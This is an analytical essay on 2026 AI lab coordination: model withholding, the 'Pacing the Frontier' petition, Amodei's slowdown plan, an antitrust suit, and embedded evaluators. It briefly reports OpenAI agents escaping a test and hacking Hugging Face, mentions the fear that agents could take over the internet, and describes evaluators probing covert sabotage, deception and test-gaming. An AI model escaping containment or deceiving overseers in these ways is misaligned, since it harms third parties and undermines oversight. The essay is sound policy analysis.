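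OpenAI agreed. Altman told employees that this was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. The limited preview began on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), however, OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had then cleared the model and OpenAI had scheduled its public release for 9 July.

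OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it had just watched the government force a competitor's best model off the market. A person familiar with the export order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House. An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

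The GPT-5.6 preview was the closest a rival came to withholding a whole model, as Anthropic had done. It is good evidence that a government can get competing companies to accept similar delays, but it does little to show that they would match each other's delays without government involvement.

Axios credited Anthropic's announcement with jolting the administration into the role of gatekeeper. A company's warning can therefore lead to restrictions on its rivals even if none of them voluntarily follows its example. But the government used its new role most harshly against Anthropic, which had given the warning, and other developers may conclude they should say less about what their models can do.

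### Other explanations for the restriction

Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. A week after the announcement, Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argued that the real difficulty for big cloud companies is opportunity cost, because computing power used for one customer can't be used for another. Anthropic faced the same choice with an expensive model. Once their free use ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. OpenAI later charged $5 and $30 for the largest GPT-5.6 model. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic at first included it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, which also suggests that computing power was scarce.

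A capacity shortage would explain a small launch, but not Anthropic's choice of users. Anthropic could have sold the limited capacity to whoever paid most, but instead gave free use to organisations that maintain important software. A shortage also does not explain why Anthropic blocked security work in Fable 5 after making the same underlying model available to the public. Limited capacity probably made the April decision less of a sacrifice, but it was probably not the main reason for it.

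Others suspected a publicity stunt. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was praising a model that outsiders could not evaluate. After Fable's release, Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathised with the cynics, since Anthropic had started selling a version of its supposedly too dangerous model within two months.

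The independent tests make it hard to dismiss the danger as hype, even though the announcement was good publicity. Anthropic had also said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had safeguards, and Fable's safeguards targeted the abilities Anthropic had warned about.

Anthropic might also have feared legal trouble if criminals used its model, though there is no public evidence that this drove the decision. If it did, the restriction would support Askell and colleagues' argument that liability makes companies more careful, and would be weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to lose money for safety.

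Government pressure is a poor explanation for the original decision. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials in April, but Axios reported that the government's request to OpenAI in June was the first of its kind. If that is right, nobody in the government had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview before its launch. Officials only later tried to keep access narrow.

Safety best explains whom Anthropic chose to give access and what it continued to block. How much the company sacrificed is less clear, because it gave up two months of general sales of its best model but its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the same quarter.

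### What two months bought defenders

Anthropic's partners had 63 days between the announcement and Fable's release, and many had already been using the model for several weeks. Based on the rates Epoch AI reports, the 21 organisations recorded about as many serious flaws in April and May as they would have in six months of 2025. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of its usual testing in under three weeks.

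Much of this gain may have come from the free use. Anthropic could have paid for a similar search with an older model, and defenders would probably have found many of the same flaws. The restriction itself kept attackers from using Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws while Anthropic's partners repaired them. Epoch AI thought that if such skill were widely available, everyone would probably have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

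Anthropic could not have kept this lead for long. The seven-month estimate is relative to the trend, and Anthropic's rivals were ahead of the trend too. On 26 June, eleven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in browser software. If Anthropic had held back its model for another month, OpenAI's would have been public by then.

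The two months also gave Anthropic time to prepare better safeguards. In the month before Fable's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Attackers therefore did not get unrestricted access to the abilities of Mythos Preview on 9 June, and the partners kept some of their advantage afterwards.

The benefits were uneven. When a Glasswing partner repaired a flaw in a widely used browser or operating system, everyone who installed the update was safer. But a hospital or small company outside the programme could not use the model to check its own software. OpenAI's wider programme gave more people that ability, although admitting thousands of people makes it more likely that one of them will misuse the access.

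## The calls for slower development in September 2026 and the antitrust lawsuit

On 4 June 2026, five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic called for a way to pause frontier AI development worldwide. The proposal came from Jack Clark, by then an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, according to Quartz (2026). They wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same.

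Clark and Favaro wanted leading labs in several countries to agree in advance on what would start a pause and what would end it. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change which company was ahead (quoted in *What's Happening Now*). Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause alone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* said the proposal lacked specifics. The proposal also did not commit Anthropic to anything, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

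### The July petition

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The employees warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

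The statement had 1,224 signatures after a day, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

Amodei signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. The petition is therefore fairly good evidence of what those two companies were willing to support in public, but poor evidence that their employees would defy them.

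#### The signatories' reservations

Seventy signatories added public comments, which akrolsmir (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the Frontier*. Several had doubts about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called it "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Lauren Deason, also at Meta, wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace would mean.

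Others worried about who would control AI. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves, and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders could not examine.

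The signatories also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing a mechanism voluntarily, before the government got involved. Dylan Moore of OpenAI thought the United States should not slow down while its competitors kept going. Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust law among the obstacles.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the petition as vague because "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of tests today or future ones that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it because it allowed people with different views to sign. The ambiguity makes the number of signatures less informative, because the total counts Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown, the same as someone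 who hopes there will never be one.

The petition may still have helped. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs can see that the others also want to slow down. That is true in an assurance game. But employees who have just said that their employer can't risk going first give rivals little evidence about whether it will hold back.

### Amodei's three steps

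On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which worried him because he thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

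Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when others called for a pause, because he didn't know what developers would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company that slowed down without doing more safety research would therefore gain little of this benefit.

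He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer takes in outside assessors, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

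Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. He wrote that some forms of the second would need government support for legal reasons. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that, for the third, he thought the most achievable agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

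### Nine hours on 12 September

Three rivals endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. The times below come from Berkowitz, and the last column separates what each man promised from what he only approved of.

| US Eastern time | Who | What he approved | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | The essay: "Dario is right" | Nothing |
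| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI, in a response that week |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction, with details still to work out | Nothing |

Musk's support was the most surprising. He had signed a 2023 open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause, but he had pointedly not joined the industry's own joint calls for a slowdown. Neither he nor Hassabis committed his company to anything. Amodei and Altman promised to let outsiders monitor their companies, which would make a later slowdown easier to verify. Nobody named a rate of progress, a date, or a model to delay.

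That Saturday, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was also a concession, although it was not part of Amodei's plan. Postponing a share sale can be expensive, but it does not require a company to develop models more slowly. OpenAI may also have had financial reasons to wait.

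Altman became more specific over the following days. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. He gave no figure, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI had kept this promise.

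The endorsements are therefore only slightly better evidence than an ordinary statement of principles. Agreeing with a competitor's plan is awkward for an executive and would be embarrassing to take back, but the companies had a strong reason to look responsible. Berkowitz noted that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators were pressing the House Speaker to act on AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Endorsing a slower pace may have looked like the best way to avoid harsher rules.

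### The replies from Washington and the industry

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. His challenge was reasonable for steps a company can take alone, such as giving evaluators access and moving staff to safety research. But it is a poor test of whether the companies sincerely want a joint slowdown. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company without an agreement does better to race even if it would much prefer that they all slow down, so continuing at full speed would not show that it had lied.

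President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". He also asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that, if strongly enforced, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's suspicion, because a company trying to capture its regulator would not ask for rules that might ruin it. Amodei's plan was much milder than the rules Trump described. On 19 September, Trump said that he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details.

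The industry was divided too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though his company's chief scientist had signed the July petition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips developers use, questioned the need for new regulation. The support of four leading developers therefore left out some companies whose restraint might matter. If Meta expected its rivals to slow down, it could see a chance to catch up.

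### Talks about a joint standards body

Some of the companies had been working together before Amodei's essay. On 14 July, Hassabis had proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing such a body before 12 September (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the companies had been in contact for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

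These talks make the endorsements by Altman and Hassabis less surprising. They also make it misleading to describe the day as purely parallel restraint, because the three companies had at least discussed common standards. But the reported talks did not include SpaceXAI, so they don't explain Musk's support, and there is no public evidence that they covered the pace of model development.

The companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new rules, as 李 wrote in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. By 24 September they planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier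 AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Under the plan, SAFA would do four things:

- support tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for independent auditors

None of these would limit the speed of development, so SAFA would implement the common standards in Amodei's second step but not the limits on progress. Its planners had not decided whether it would also test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. They did not expect Meta or many developers of freely available models to face evaluation at first. Some people in the industry feared SAFA would make it harder for developers of such models to compete. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum,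 an earlier safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A developer could decline to join SAFA, and Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. As of early December, there was still no report of a launch, although the companies' target date had not passed. The talks show that three rivals can work together on the details of a safety institution, but not yet that any of them would accept a ruling from it that cost them money.

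### Why antitrust law makes it safer to act alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Each of these requires at least two parties, so a company does not violate Section 1 by deciding on its own to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, uses OpenAI's charter to show how fine this distinction can be. A promise only to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival might be purely unilateral. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting the rival, and the rival would presumably have to consent to that help. This could make the arrangement an illegal agreement to produce less.

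Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Joint safety research would usually come under this more lenient test. A joint pause is legally riskier because the companies would be agreeing to limit their output, a standard example of what antitrust law was meant to prevent. Felstead thinks such a pause could also be the most useful safety measure available.

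A safety motive might not protect an agreement between developers to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason does not allow a court to conclude that competition itself is harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they said that competition was making AI dangerous.

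Companies may legally behave alike, even while watching one another, as long as they have not agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough for an antitrust case to proceed. But an agreement doesn't have to be written. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court found that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by accepting an invitation to a common plan, if they know the plan requires joint action.

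The assurance game from earlier shows how the risk of lawsuits can lead a company to act unilaterally even where an agreement would work better. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful after seeing it take a public step alone. Being careful then has an expected payoff of 1.8. An agreement that made the rival's care certain would bring a payoff of 3, minus the expected cost of lawsuits. If that cost is more than 1.2, the company does better without the agreement. Antitrust law hinders coordination more in a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies need binding penalties and a court would not enforce a penalty in an illegal contract.

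Antitrust law also affects what companies say about their motives. A developer that slows down after a rival does is legally safer if it can cite its own reasons. This may partly explain why OpenAI and Google did not mention Anthropic when they restricted their security models. A company's public silence about a rival's example is therefore weak evidence that it was not influenced.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

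On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to coordinate a slowdown, and that this will reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition "has an anticompetitive effect on consumers".

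The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private agreements that served their own interests.

The plaintiffs' strongest facts are the order of events and the earlier talks. Amodei publicly proposed a common plan to his competitors, and the leaders of three rival companies publicly approved it within hours. At least two of those companies had already been discussing joint standards with Anthropic for weeks. These events resemble the invitation and acceptance in *Interstate Circuit*.

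The companies did not immediately comment, but they have some good arguments. Nobody agreed on a rate, a date or a penalty, and two of the four men promised nothing. Amodei had written that limits on progress would need government support, which suggests he was proposing a future agreement rather than making one. Admitting evaluators doesn't restrict anyone's output, and each company can do it independently. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after the essay, so it would be hard to prove that subscribers would otherwise have had a better model sooner.

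The claim that the companies had already agreed to slow down looks weak on the public facts. But no ruling had been reported by early December, and the plaintiffs might obtain private messages that strengthen their case. The suit may also discourage restraint before any judge decides it. If several of the companies now delay models at about the same time, the plaintiffs can cite the delays as evidence that the companies are carrying out the alleged agreement. A company would then increase its legal risk by matching a rival's safety measure, which is the response that optimists about coordination hope for.

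### Ways to cooperate legally

Felstead made four proposals in March, six months before the suit. The lawsuit is a useful test of them because the plaintiffs are private subscribers. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute a company, but that wouldn't stop customers from suing.

| Proposal | Who must act | Does it cover a joint slowdown? | Does it protect against subscribers' suits? |
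|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law that encourages joint research | Congress | Yes, if Congress removes the present exclusion of agreements to limit output | Partly, by limiting damages to actual losses |
| Create an exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks | Congress | No, mainly shared information about risks | Yes, for the sharing it covers |
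| Issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Probably not, since they would protect safety research | No |
| Review a specific plan in advance | Justice Department, when companies ask | Possibly | No |

The guidelines are the easiest to adopt. The two agencies withdrew their old ones in December 2024, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against withdrawing them. New guidelines could make companies less nervous about testing each other's models or sharing reports of accidents, but they would do little for a joint slowdown.

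The first proposal is the only one designed to permit a slowdown. Felstead would limit it to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, and require the restriction to be temporary, transparent and open to review. These conditions would help prevent companies from using safety as an excuse to fix the market. They fit a pause after a failed test better than the general limit on progress that Amodei wants, which would have no single triggering event and no obvious end. Congress would also have to tell courts that reduced risk counts as a benefit, or companies could lose for the same reason the engineers did in 1978.

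Amodei asked for less than this, wanting the government only to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", without necessarily taking part in them. Permission to talk would help companies design limits, but they would still need legal protection to adopt them together. Even this smaller request faced opposition. At a Senate hearing that month, the Republican Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, arguing that they could collude and stifle competition.

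Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He was right that OpenAI could begin, since it could admit evaluators, strengthen its monitoring, publish its test results and slow its own development without asking anyone. Evaluators who publish their findings could also give rivals some confidence in one another without private talks between the companies. The three companies could probably write testing standards together too, if they did not use them to shut out competitors. But they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed on a common limit on how fast models may improve, and Altman's statement does not reduce that risk.

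## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The only step in Amodei's plan that a company could take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Amodei wanted them to check safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods and finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Rivals can see what a company releases but not what it is training, so a company could delay its products while privately using stronger models to build even stronger ones.

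Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo thinks testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

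Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors represent government agencies that can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct. METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has no such powers. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas evaluators can put pressure on an AI company mainly by publishing theirs. Their influence therefore depends largely on what they are allowed to publish.

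Four days after the essay, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought the standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

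These ties have not stopped METR from criticising the company. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, since no law requires Anthropic to let METR keep working inside the company.

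### From promise to practice

METR staff had already been working inside Anthropic for a month when Amodei made the commitment on 12 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

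On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for six METR employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard more easily than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

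Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Amodei's essay, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
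- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will monitor training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

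### The terms compared

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes most of METR's terms at Anthropic. The terms at OpenAI vary, and the most detailed account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessment, including how much AI speeds up research | One agreed area each |
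| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, records and employees |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in preset categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
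| Delay | METR published its main report a week after finishing the work | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment but gets free use of Anthropic's models | Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | OpenAI, for the same reason, and the Apollo and Transluce pilots have fixed lengths |

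OpenAI's version is much narrower. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

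OpenAI's arrangement also has some good features. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to that committee if OpenAI's executives obstruct it. It will also report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement.

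### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator what the documents leave out, but at OpenAI they need permission. If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

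OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful about such conversations. On 9 October, five weeks before announcing the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

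The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

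Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the researchers shared. But the dismissals may make evaluators' work harder whichever account is right, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what they are allowed to share has good reason to say less to METR, even in an approved interview.

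### What METR found at Anthropic

The OpenAI pilots had barely started by early December, so the best evidence of what embedded evaluators can do comes from Anthropic. METR's team there, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked for eleven weeks. It conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

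METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to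 the tests.

The public can't check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do it. But the information is also commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction to avoid accelerating AI development or to protect its business. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

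Under METR's earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed an entire review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's written report. When METR had deeper access, it got better evidence but had to withhold more of it.

On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company for the full evidence.

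METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic believed and what it told the public. In August the company had announced that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

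Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. METR's report probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it had not, although the share sale may explain the timing just as well.

### How closely OpenAI matched Anthropic

This is the clearest case so far of one developer following another's safety step. Altman responded to Amodei's promise by promising the same kind of access, and OpenAI acted on it within about two months. By contrast, when the companies restricted their security models earlier in the year, OpenAI's access programme had started before Anthropic's.

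But OpenAI had other reasons to let outsiders in. Its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and it had worked with Apollo before. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the November announcement did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. After the attack, OpenAI would probably have admitted more outsiders even without Anthropic's example. That example better explains why Altman promised employee-like access, which OpenAI has not yet provided.

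There is much weaker evidence that the other large American developers matched Anthropic. In September, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without promising evaluators at SpaceXAI or Google, and Meta's Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Any of their companies may have made its own arrangements since then. In November, Amodei was still asking for a law on embedded evaluators. Such a law would matter most for companies that do not want them.

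The step also required fairly little sacrifice, since neither company had to delay a model or give up sales. Both did let outsiders see valuable secrets, and Anthropic accepted some political risk, because METR's findings led to calls for new regulation. OpenAI's willingness to follow is therefore decent evidence that rivals can match each other on openness, but weaker evidence that they would match a slowdown.

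### What evaluators can verify without power

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on existing tests may only have learned to do well on tests.

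Even speed is hard to measure. If Anthropic had promised to improve its models no more than 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would suggest that it had broken its promise. But 1.5 is at the edge of the confidence interval, and some of the other analyses would suggest that Anthropic had kept its promise. An evaluator could much more reliably check a yes-or-no promise, such as one to stop a particular training run.

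OpenAI's pilots cover how models behave and whether safeguards work. They don't cover speed, so they could not reassure Anthropic that OpenAI had slowed down. METR works inside both companies and could in principle apply the same measure of speed to each, but OpenAI would have to agree to a wider scope.

Delays in publication also matter because they can give a developer time to race unnoticed. In the repeated game described earlier, if a developer can race for three rounds before anyone notices, developers will hold back only if they value the next round at least 69% as much as the present one. A secret race would show up first in models that a company uses only internally, which Transluce may not write about.

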